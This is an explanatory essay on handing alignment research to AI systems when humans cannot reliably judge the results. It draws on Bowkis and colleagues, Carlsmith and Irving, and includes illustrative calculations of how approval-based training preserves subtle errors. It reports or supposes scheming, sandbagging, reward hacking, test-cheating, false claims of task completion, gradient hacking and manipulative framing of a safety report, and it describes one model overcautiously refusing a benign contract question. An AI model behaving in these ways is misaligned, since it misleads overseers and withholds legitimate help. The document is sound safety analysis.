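# Delegating alignment research to AI when people cannot reliably judge the results

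## What it means to hand alignment research to AI, and why people want to

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The problem is unsolved, and few people work on it. One leading plan is therefore to have AI systems do much of the research, including research on how to make the next, more capable system safe.

Suppose a company follows that plan. Thousands of copies of its current system spend some months studying the system that will replace it. Their report covers several hundred experiments, offers a theory of why the new system behaves as it does, and concludes that the new system is very unlikely to be working secretly against its makers. The company's researchers confirm that the code runs and the statistics are in order, and they find no errors in the reasoning. Yet the conclusion rests on a few judgments that no reviewer knows how to check, such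 as how much a system's behaviour in a test reveals about its behaviour outside one. If the company relies on the report to release the new system and the report is wrong, the first clear sign of the error may be the harm the system does.

The case is invented, but it follows a programme that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. In their sketch, copies of Agent N work with human researchers to study Agent N+1. Together they use all the evidence to estimate how likely Agent N+1 is to be free of scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This estimate is called an overall safety assessment. If it is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Agent 0 must be trustworthy, because it supplies the evidence about Agent 1, which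 in turn supplies the evidence about Agent 2. The steps between agents must also be small enough that each agent can do the research its successor calls for.

### Rewards, proxies and fuzzy tasks

Companies train such systems partly by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, attempts a task, and a person or a program scores the attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score, called the reward, can come from running tests if the task is coding, but for an essay or a research plan it has to come from a person's opinion or from a second model that stands in for that person.

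A reward is nearly always a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for what people care about. For example, a benchmark score for honesty is a proxy for honesty. A model can score well on a proxy without doing what people want, and training gives it many chances to find ways to do so. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, as when a coding agent that cannot fix a bug edits the test that exposes it.

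Alignment researchers depend on proxies more than most researchers do. They want to know whether a powerful system will do harm once people rely on it, but they cannot safely test this by giving it the chance to do serious harm. So, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they study proxies such as honesty evaluations, readings of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker and safer models. Somebody then has to decide how much these proxies reveal about how the powerful system will behave.

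That last decision is a different kind of task from most of the work leading up to it. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A task is crisp if people can verify its success and experts agree about it, such as writing the code that runs an honesty evaluation or proving a theorem about a training method. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. An example is deciding what the results of the honesty evaluation imply about how the model will behave after release.

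People can correctly judge some fuzzy questions, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down the exact rule. The problem is what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically wrong, not just uncertain. A central example is estimating from many experiments how likely a new model is to be scheming. In capabilities research, by contrast, researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and run the benchmark again. Many alignment tasks also look clear-cut but still depend on fuzzy judgments. Red teaming, the search for situations in which a model misbehaves, produces counts and transcripts, but somebody has to choose which misbehaviour to look for and decide how to read each transcript.

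### The case for delegation

The argument for delegating alignment research to AI starts from speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help people build still more capable ones. In the other, safe access to capable systems helps people handle the next ones safely. He is most frightened by scenarios in which the first loop runs on fast, plentiful AI labour while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". In those scenarios, the humans run out of time unless little safety work turns out to be needed. Carlsmith also wants to slow the first loop, but he worries that long pauses will be hard to achieve. The remaining option is to speed up the second loop with AI labour too.

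Meeting this need might seem to require solving alignment first, since people would have to be able to trust the AI system with alignment research. Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed in 2022 that researchers instead aim for a minimal viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Here it would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the alignment of more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet, or have to share everything it knew, as long as what it shared was sometimes helpful. A field short of talent could then use computing power to do more research.

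Leike's optimism also depended on a premise he repeated in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. The whole plan depends on this premise, because a model that generates a thousand alignment ideas is close to useless unless somebody can pick out the good one. Leike's answer to doubters was that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, then proposals written by people will run into the same obstacle. That is a fair point about adoption, but it leaves open whether people are equally likely to catch errors in human and AI proposals.

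In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to pursue this idea, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. It set the team a four-year deadline and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The plan, as described in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to work out how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities, and he moved to Anthropic, a rival laboratory. That disagreement is weak evidence about whether the plan can work, and interest in the idea continued after the team was dissolved.

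Carlsmith gave the most careful defence of delegating alignment research to AI. He uses "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, and he compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, meaning an aligned system far more capable than any person. On one route, humans do all the research. On the other, they first build an alignment MVP and continue with its help. Carlsmith holds that building the MVP is no harder than building the aligned superintelligence. This is nearly true by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would do alignment research safely and better than any human expert, and so would itself count as an alignment MVP. If the humans-only route is feasible, then so is the MVP route. The MVP route may also be feasible when the humans-only route is not, since people who can't design a safe superintelligence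 unaided may still be able to build a research system that helps them do it. Carlsmith adds that hardly anyone imagines people building superintelligence by hand. Most people imagine AI gradually taking over capabilities research, and he sees no reason to think about alignment research differently.

The plan needs the MVP to be easier than the superintelligence, not just no harder, because otherwise building it first would gain nothing. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, but concedes that this can be disputed. A sceptic could argue that original alignment research takes a deep understanding of how minds can be steered, and that any system with that understanding is already dangerous, so people would face most of the problem before they had the AI's help. Carlsmith instead expects that any AI able to wrest control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, so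 somebody will probably have a system that can do this research before control is lost. Whether they could get the research out of it safely remains an open question, and he is less confident about that.

A company might also build an alignment MVP and then give it too little time or computing power, which Carlsmith counts among the serious risks. As a rough guide to the starting point, Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that in a sample week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted to safety work about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI itself drove. The company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model does, so the figures understate the effort by an unknown amount.

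### How much people keep in their own hands

"Automating alignment research" covers arrangements that rely on human judgment to quite different degrees. With assistance, a researcher chooses the question, uses AI to write code or run experiments, and decides what the results mean. With delegation and human review, an AI agent proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports the results, and people judge the report. An agent that does this for an alignment problem is called an automated alignment researcher. With full hand-off, people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

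Carlsmith stresses that an alignment MVP does not imply hand-off. People could let a fully automated process run, evaluate its work as it appears, and step in only when they see a problem. This keeps humans from slowing everything down, but safety then depends on their noticing the problem.

The division of work between people and agents is likely to change over time. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents improve scores on alignment metrics and build test environments, while people set the targets and put the safety assessment together. Later, agents invent the metrics and increasingly write the assessments, and the human researchers become more like a funding body reading reports from its grant-holders. The Next Web, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and code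 is among the easier things to review. According to Raj, around 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, and of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that automated monitors flag each week, about 50 reach a person. Those monitors look for dangerous actions, and checking whether 30,000 agents have drawn the right conclusions from their experiments would take far more reading.

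By late 2026 the laboratories described their own research as heavily automated, mostly citing figures they had produced themselves. Anthropic published an index of AI's share in its research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Raj reports that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of that work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February; "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and no measured area ran without people. These ratings came from Claude itself. The Chinese outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes about 15,000 sampled tasks that Claude investigated and a separate Claude model graded. The one outside check came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which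 examined internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributes most of the gain, with significant uncertainty, to the use of AI, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other people cannot repeat the check. Anthropic's staff put their own productivity at around 12 times its unaided level, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The article also repeats OpenAI's aim of having,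 by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

None of these numbers is specifically about alignment research, and METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, which are towards the crisp end of the spectrum. The 2026 experiments in which agents did alignment research have the same restriction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Progress could therefore be fast on the crisp part of the work but very limited on the part that determines whether a safety assessment is right.

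### Three ways to fail

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways automated alignment research can go wrong. The most discussed is sabotage. If the agents doing the research are scheming, they may corrupt the results or sandbag, which means holding back good ideas they could produce.

Agents and people may also work as hard as they can, fail to find a way of aligning the next system, and know that they have failed. This outcome is bad but tolerable, since the company can decline to build or release the system. Carlsmith points out that automated research would be worth having even in this case, because it can supply evidence of danger that might persuade people to hold back.

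The remaining possibility, and the focus of what follows, is false confidence. Agents with no hidden aim produce research that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake. Reviewers approve the research, and the company releases a misaligned system, believing it has shown the system to be safe. Ruling out sabotage would therefore not rule this out. Human researchers can mislead themselves in the same way, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the danger is greater with AI, partly because training a system to win human approval tends to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

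## The argument that mistakes would survive human review

Bowkis and colleagues assume that Agent 0 is not scheming, that no later agent sets out to sabotage the research, and that people review the results before relying on them. Even with these assumptions, which are favorable to the plan, they conclude that the research could end in false confidence. Their argument depends on several separate premises, some much better supported than others.

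### How honest work can add up to a wrong assessment

Each round of research ends in an overall safety assessment, which might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one researcher's considered judgment. The company can go ahead only if the assessment shows low risk, and the assessment is useful only if it is calibrated. For example, of the systems given a 1 per cent chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should actually scheme. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days, but a company that releases a handful of frontier systems a year has no such record. A single serious error could also be irreversible.

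If Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues mention this requirement only in a footnote. Even with no hidden aim, Agent N+1 might produce work that nobody can evaluate, and people could then no longer use each agent's research to assess the next agent.

The next premise is that researchers can measure alignment only through proxies. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, gave an example of how a proxy can mislead careful people when he discussed the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (June 2026). Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it to write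 poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but was quite willing to write horrible racist poems. Anyone who tested it only on factual questions would have seen a good score and wrongly concluded that it avoided racism in general.

That mistake did little harm, since somebody could read the poems. It is also a single anecdote about an old, weak model. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, suggested to him that much more capable models would surely carry a lesson such as "don't be racist" over from prose to verse. Irving accepts that generalisation may improve with capability but thinks people rely on this too heavily. He gives the more recent example of Claude Fable refusing to help with a question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack. This failure is trivial, but it shows that the newest models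 still misapply what they learned in training.

Judging the proxies is likely to get harder as the systems improve. More capable systems can design more elaborate experiments, which take more skill to evaluate, and they also have more ways to misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues mention the possibility of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Researchers who assumed their system could not do this would have no reason to test for it.

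On questions that people cannot reliably judge, a model that learns from flawed human judgments will repeat the flaws. The resulting errors can occur within an individual study, for instance when an agent misinterprets the results of an honesty test and its reviewers make the same mistake. They can also occur when someone badly combines studies that are each correct, including in how uncertain they say their results are. Choosing what to study is also hard to supervise, and a research programme could leave out the important question even if each of its parts is sound.

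As evidence that models already produce misleading work, Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and figures that developers reported about their own models in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and the figures cover only behaviour that the developers caught. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures are therefore good evidence that models produce misleading work when they cannot succeed honestly, but almost no evidence of how much of it gets past reviewers.

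### Why reviewers might miss more in AI research than in human research

Human alignment researchers also have to make judgments that nobody can check. The paper's argument therefore depends on errors in AI research being harder to spot than errors in human research, and the paper gives five reasons to believe they are.

The most important reason mistakes would survive review is optimisation pressure. People write papers to please reviewers too, but training adjusts a model towards approval far more directly and thoroughly than a career adjusts a scientist. Training removes the errors reviewers can recognise and leaves the ones they can't. A reviewer with a blind spot is like the weak opponent in an example Irving gave 80,000 Hours. A Go program that trains against one weak opponent soon learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses horribly to a strong one. Irving noticed the same thing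 in himself as an amateur, when playing too many games against much weaker players made him worse.

A second reason is that reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes their colleagues make, and AI systems make different ones. The paper's example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what the test is for. Anyone who notices the file name can fix it in seconds. A harder problem is that models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so the wording of a test could reveal its purpose in ways a human reviewer would not think to check.

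Agents can write far more papers than people can, so even at the same error rate there are more errors in total, and reviewers who have to work quickly will miss more of them. Errors also spread once agents invent their own metrics, because a flaw in a metric affects every later study that tries to improve the score.

The most speculative reason is that the solution to aligning a superintelligence might rely on arguments people cannot follow, perhaps because it uses concepts foreign to human thought or rules of thumb a model has learned from enormous amounts of data. In that case, more careful review would not help. Nobody knows whether the solution will look like this, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

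The last reason is that copies of an agent are likely to go wrong in the same places, because they share the same weights and training, whereas human researchers have had different educations.

The argument relies mainly on optimisation pressure and correlation, because both follow from how companies already build and copy models. Both can also be quantified. The two examples below use invented figures for illustration, and neither estimates the risk of any real system.

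### An illustration of selection by approval

Suppose that, at the start of training, 60 per cent of an agent's research outputs are correct, 30 per cent are plainly wrong and 10 per cent are subtly wrong. Reviewers approve 90 per cent of the correct outputs and 10 per cent of the plainly wrong ones. They also approve 90 per cent of the subtly wrong outputs, because they can't tell them from the correct ones. Each round of training raises or lowers each kind's share of the outputs in proportion to how often reviewers approve it.

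Multiplying each share by its approval rate gives the first round's results. Of every 100 outputs, reviewers approve 54 correct ones, 3 plainly wrong ones and 9 subtly wrong ones, 66 in total. Dividing each count by 66 gives the new shares, and repeating the calculation gives the shares for each later round.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Plainly wrong | Subtly wrong | All errors | Share that reviewers approve |
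|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 66.0% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 4.5% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 0.5% | 14.2% | 14.7% | 89.6% |
| Limit after many rounds | 85.7% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 90.0% |

Two rounds of training cut the error rate from 40 per cent to 14.7 per cent. But subtle errors became somewhat more common, and their share of all errors rose from a quarter to 96 per cent. More training would barely help, because reviewers approve correct and subtly wrong outputs at the same rate. The ratio of correct to subtly wrong outputs therefore stays at six to one, and the error rate never falls below one in seven, or 14.3 per cent.

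Someone who watched only the approval rate would have seen it rise from 66 to nearly 90 per cent and might reasonably have concluded that the agent had become reliable. The reviewers' experience would support that conclusion, because they would hardly ever find a mistake any more.

Now suppose that reviewers slightly prefer the subtle errors and approve 95 per cent of them, as could easily happen if the wrong answer is tidier than the truth or closer to what the reviewers already believed. The error rate still falls at first, to about 16 per cent after two rounds. It then rises, because each further round makes subtle errors about 5.6 per cent more common relative to correct work. After 20 rounds about 33 per cent of all outputs are subtly wrong, and after 26 rounds the agent makes more errors than it did before training. The approval rate rises throughout, reaching about 92 per cent by round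 26.

A small change in the other direction gives a much better result. If reviewers approve 80 per cent of subtle errors, and so still miss most of them, 20 rounds reduce the subtly wrong share to about 1.6 per cent. Weak judgment is enough if it slightly favours correct answers, because training applies that preference many times. The argument therefore depends heavily on how a hard-to-supervise task is defined. For Bowkis and colleagues to be right, there must be important questions on which reviewers, however good they are in general, either cannot tell right from wrong at all or tend to prefer the wrong answer. Whether such questions exist depends on what people can judge, so this calculation can't establish it.

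The example's simplifications could understate or overstate the problem. It treats the kinds of output as fixed, but real training changes what a model can do. A model might discover new subtle errors that win even more approval, or it might become a better researcher in general and make fewer mistakes of every kind, including those that no reviewer would have caught. The example also unrealistically assumes that reviewers never learn.

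### An illustration of shared assumptions

Correlation between studies can mislead an assessor even if no study contains a mistake. In the paper's example, Agent N writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten may rely on the persona selection model, a theory that a system's behaviour reflects a character drawn out by training. If the theory is wrong, none of the ten papers supports the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers for this case, but invented ones can illustrate how large the effect can be.

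Suppose that, before reading anything, an assessor puts the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming at 30 per cent. A study has an 80 per cent chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40 per cent chance if it is scheming, because schemers sometimes pass tests. All ten papers report favourable results.

If the papers are independent, each favourable result halves the odds of scheming, since such a result is half as likely from a schemer as from a safe system. The odds start at 3 to 7, so ten favourable results divide them by 1,024 and reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,400. Most people who believed that evidence would be happy to release the system.

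Now let all ten papers share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, whether or not the system is scheming. If it is false, the tests can't tell a schemer from a safe system, and each comes out favourable with probability 0.8 in either case. A schemer can then produce ten favourable papers in two ways. The assumption may be true and the schemer may get through ten working tests, which is very unlikely. Or the assumption may be false, and then the schemer does exactly as well as a safe system would. Compared with a safe system, the schemer's chance of ten favourable papers is

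0.9 × (0.4 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

So the ten papers together divide the odds of scheming by about ten, not by the roughly one thousand that the assessor got by treating them as independent. The chance of scheming is then about 4.1 per cent, roughly a hundred times the assessor's figure. Each paper reported its results correctly, and the assessor's only mistake was to multiply them together.

More research of the same kind would do little to reduce the risk. Five favourable papers leave a risk of 5.2 per cent, ten leave 4.1 per cent, and a hundred also leave 4.1 per cent, because almost all of the remaining risk lies in the case where the assumption is false and the tests are uninformative. Work on the assumption itself would help far more. If it brought the chance that the assumption is false down to 1 per cent, the same ten papers would leave a risk of about 0.5 per cent. This is awkward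 for a company with thousands of agents, because those agents are best at running more experiments.

An assessor who knows about the assumption can allow for it, as the calculation just did. The problem is assumptions that nobody has listed. These can come from the agents, for instance if one reward model trained them all and passed on its biases. They can also come from prejudices that human reviewers share, or from methods and concepts that the whole field uses. It is easy to see that two papers rely on the same technique for reading a model's internal activity, but other dependencies are harder to find. A group of papers can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. In the same way, if two fair coins are tossed, the two results and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1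 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside fails at once.

There is some direct evidence that models share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher when the models came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. It was also higher among more accurate models, which suggests that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Some of this may be harmless, because a few wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and better models may choose those more often. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from alignment research. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat a second model's agreement as an independent opinion.

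### Whether other AI reviewers would catch the rest

If people miss certain errors, a company could have other models look for them. Research on AI peer review gives this idea some support. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, because some caught errors that others missed. A second benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), used 177 planted errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Its three strongest reviewers found between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtle ones.

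In the selection example, reviewers approved 90 per cent of the subtle errors. At detection rates like these, they would approve only 27 to 43 per cent, which would eliminate the errors within a few rounds.

The rates probably overstate how well reviewers would catch a model's own errors, though. A model trained for a reviewer's approval has, in effect, spent thousands of training rounds learning which errors that reviewer misses, so its remaining errors should be harder to find than ones planted by someone without that training. The quality of the tools also varies widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, two open-weight systems built to review machine-learning papers found less than 3 per cent of the errors in either field, so a company that relied on one of them would have had no good reason to feel reassured.

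All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. By contrast, Claude Code found 91 per cent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing and running small programs to check them. This pattern fits the division between crisp and fuzzy work. A program can test a number on the page, but to notice an omission a reviewer has to know what should have been there, and the worst flaw in a safety assessment may well be an experiment that nobody thought of running. Seven errors are weak evidence, however. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how much human work the pooled reviews would create, and nobody knows whether his planted errors resemble those in real papers.

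### Human error and the self-correction of science

One objection is that human research is full of undetected errors too, and whole fields can be wrong for decades, so it is not obvious that automation makes things worse. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research has this problem. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled, which was widely accepted without good evidence. They still argue that automation probably makes things worse, but their five reasons only support a prediction, because they report no measurement that compares reviewed AI research on alignment with equivalent human research.

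The comparison between human and AI research also matters more when a company is deciding whether to automate its research than when it is deciding whether to release a system. Before automating, the company needs to know whether agents do worse than people, and it has to weigh any loss of reliability against the danger that human research comes too late. The release decision depends on whether the evidence is good enough, whoever produced it. Finding that human and AI research were equally unreliable would therefore not help justify the release, though it would be some defence of automation.

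A better objection is that science corrects itself. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give up the aether, and physics has been enormously successful without any guarantee that individual physicists judge well. Carlsmith argues similarly that much alignment research looks to him like normal science, which humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating, so people should be correspondingly optimistic about evaluating that part.

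Bowkis and colleagues answer first that correction works well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology, where they are not. Alignment may be closer to psychology, in which case its literature at a given moment could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and nobody could tell which. Their second and more important answer is that correction is possible only if people survive the mistake. Physicists could believe in the aether until 1905 because the belief did no harm. If a company releases a misaligned and very powerful system because of a wrong assessment, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

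This problem is less severe in capabilities research, which Irving illustrated to 80,000 Hours with the history of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. By his account, the program once appeared superhuman when it played against itself and its past versions, but then a human player beat it easily. The team changed something and tried again. Irving then imagines that attempts to supervise very advanced systems fail 20 per cent of the time for both capabilities and alignment. If capabilities work failed, the company would get a weak model, notice sooner or later and lose a generation of models. If alignment work failed, the model would take over and nobody would be in a position to fix the mistake. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay adds that capabilities research can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue or chip production, while alignment relies on human judgment that may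 be faulty.

Reed reasonably objected that if a training signal too weak to judge superhuman work produces bad habits, as with the Go program and its weak opponent, it should also hold back capabilities, and the dangerous system might never arrive. Irving replied that developers would notice the weakness and tinker until they fixed it, though he acknowledged that other researchers expect capabilities to stall at this point. The argument therefore holds only if trial and error carries capabilities past the human level while the ability to judge alignment lags behind. This is a forecast, though it seems plausible because a weak model is easy to notice.

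Alignment researchers do get some practice, since they learn from the visible misbehavior of today's models. While people still check the important results, they may also notice agents' recurring mistakes and correct for them. A wrong assessment would not always end in disaster, since the flawed system might be too weak to do lasting harm or its flaws might show early. Irving grants that alignment researchers do not get "exactly one shot", but he doubts that lessons from systems below human level will carry over to systems above it. He points out that released models still hack their rewards even though companies have tried very hard to stop it. This suggests that many chances to learn may not be enough to fix a problem, but it is not an example of false confidence, because the companies knew the problem remained.

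### Asking for less evidence, and clearer evidence

Reviewers could insist on a short report, built on a few results that they can examine closely, instead of accepting one with several hundred experiments. Bowkis and colleagues take this proposal seriously. They describe a range of assessments, from one where a single experiment settles whether Agent N+1 is scheming, with nothing to combine, to one where assessors have to weigh all the evidence together. The fewer pieces of evidence an assessment needs, the simpler the dependencies among them.

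If an agent picks the key papers out of thousands, the reviewers no longer have to combine all the evidence, but they have to trust the agent's selection, which they also can't easily check. People could avoid this by fixing the list of required tests before the research begins. They would then have to decide whether passing those tests is enough, which is the original question of what a proxy reveals. Still, a short list that people chose themselves has an advantage, because they can argue about each item on it.

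Safety engineers have tools for part of the problem, such as the Bayesian belief networks the paper mentions. These diagrams record which pieces of evidence depend on which others, so that an assessor doesn't count the same support twice. In the example of the ten papers, such a diagram would have led to 4.1 per cent instead of 0.04 per cent, but only if somebody had known to include the shared assumption.

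A mathematical proof would be the clearest evidence, and two of the paper's authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, have since set out to get closer to one. In 2026 they helped to found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to raise $100–150 million at first and to automate much of its alignment research. Its founders want to pair theory with experiment, so that a false result has to pass two different kinds of check. They expect a proof to be worth a thousand experiments. They also say that even a formal proof could never give full confidence, because it will concern a simplified model and somebody will still have to judge how closely the real system resembles it.

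In its launch statement, Resolution cites the paper and says that its founders "are not confident that automation will work in time", even if the agents are not scheming. Irving and Pfau contributed to both documents, so the statement does not independently confirm the argument. It does show what they think follows from it, since they are going ahead with automation while studying how it could fail.

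## Why philosophical and conceptual questions are hardest to check

Proving more about a simplified model cannot show how closely a real system resembles it, and the experiment that would show this may be too dangerous to run. Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, and he worries most about the class that includes judgments like this one.

### Three ways of checking research

In some fields, people judge work mainly by whether a number has improved. Carlsmith calls these "number go up" domains. His standard example is a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text from the internet. Capabilities research relies heavily on such numbers, and alignment research has some too. For example, researchers can train a model to flatter its users less, then measure whether the rate of flattery fell.

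In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the other data and what new predictions it makes. These questions are less clear-cut than reading a score, but scientists have a fairly strong record of agreeing on the answers. Carlsmith gives two reasons: scientists can keep testing their ideas against rich data, and they have formal methods such as mathematical proof. Progress is harder where these are weaker. Neuroscientists, for instance, have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. One of his alignment examples is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. People can disagree about why this happened, but each explanation makes predictions about other models that researchers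 can train and test. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over biologists, because they can examine the inside of a model and run experiments at computer speed.

Conceptual research is research that data and formal methods do little to check. People think and argue about a claim until they come to a view, but they don't then find out whether they were right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In alignment, the tasks include working out how a future system might cause harm, defining what makes something an agent, and writing the overall case that a new system is safe. Some of these questions have factual answers. The new system will either cause a disaster or not, but people have to decide whether to approve its release before they know which. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging such work, because disagreements about it are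 widespread and long-lasting.

The classification depends on how people can check a result, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with predictions and mathematics. Work can move from one class to another. For example, researchers could test some older theories about deceptive AI once models became capable enough. A single project, such as one to reduce flattery, may involve all three classes. The fall in the rate of flattery is a number, explaining the fall is normal science, and concluding that the next model won't flatter its safety reviewers about something important is conceptual. Reaching that conclusion may also be what Bowkis and colleagues call a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

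One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science needs more conceptual work than the essay suggests. The reader had found conflicting figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would presumably just reproduce both figures. Somebody has to suspect that one experiment measured something else, perhaps how long the substance takes to leave the gap between two cells. The reader expected that some well-known alignment experiments also fail to measure what researchers think they measure. The example is consistent with Carlsmith's definition, since biologists can test the suspicion once somebody has it. But the mistake can go unnoticed until then, so even the checkable part of alignment research may contain mistakes of this sort.

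### The example of manipulation

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith discusses what counts as manipulating a person, a philosophical question that alignment research can't easily avoid. He was working at Anthropic by then, but he writes only for himself. He thinks that if AI systems came to manipulate people systematically, it would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Brainwashing is obviously manipulation, but it isn't obvious whether emotional rhetoric is.

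Suppose an agent has to report to a committee on whether to release the next system. The agent can predict that the committee will postpone the release if the report opens with the three tests the system failed, and approve it if the report opens with the 400 tests the system passed. Both versions contain the same true statements. The agent has to put them in some order, and the order it chooses will determine the decision. Has it manipulated the committee?

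Researchers could show the two versions to many committees, count the approvals, and ask the members, both then and a month later, whether they felt manipulated. But to interpret the results, somebody would have to decide what manipulation is. Each definition calls for a different experiment, and none of the experiments would show which definition is right. If manipulation means influence that people would object to once they understood it, the researchers should explain everything to the members and ask them again. The explanation also has to come in some order, though, and the agent can predict how the members will react to that too. If manipulation means bypassing people's reasoning, the researchers need to know how the members reached their decision, because members who have no regrets may still have been manipulated. If it means failing to put the most important facts first, somebody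 has to judge how important the three failed tests are, which is what the committee was trying to decide.

Philosophers often test a definition against particular cases, then revise the definition or their intuitions about the cases until the two fit, which they call reflective equilibrium. Two competent philosophers can do this carefully and end up with different definitions because they gave up different intuitions. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good but much less about which answers are right. A panel of philosophers could therefore give top marks to two papers with opposite conclusions about manipulation. Training an agent on those marks would teach it to write good papers but not which conclusion to reach.

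The panel could agree and still be wrong because, as Carlsmith points out, learning where a consensus forms does not show whether it is right. Futurists can at least grade old forecasts against what happened, but nobody ever gets that kind of feedback in ethics. The method is also in dispute, and one commenter on the essay warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of the philosophy that AI systems should do.

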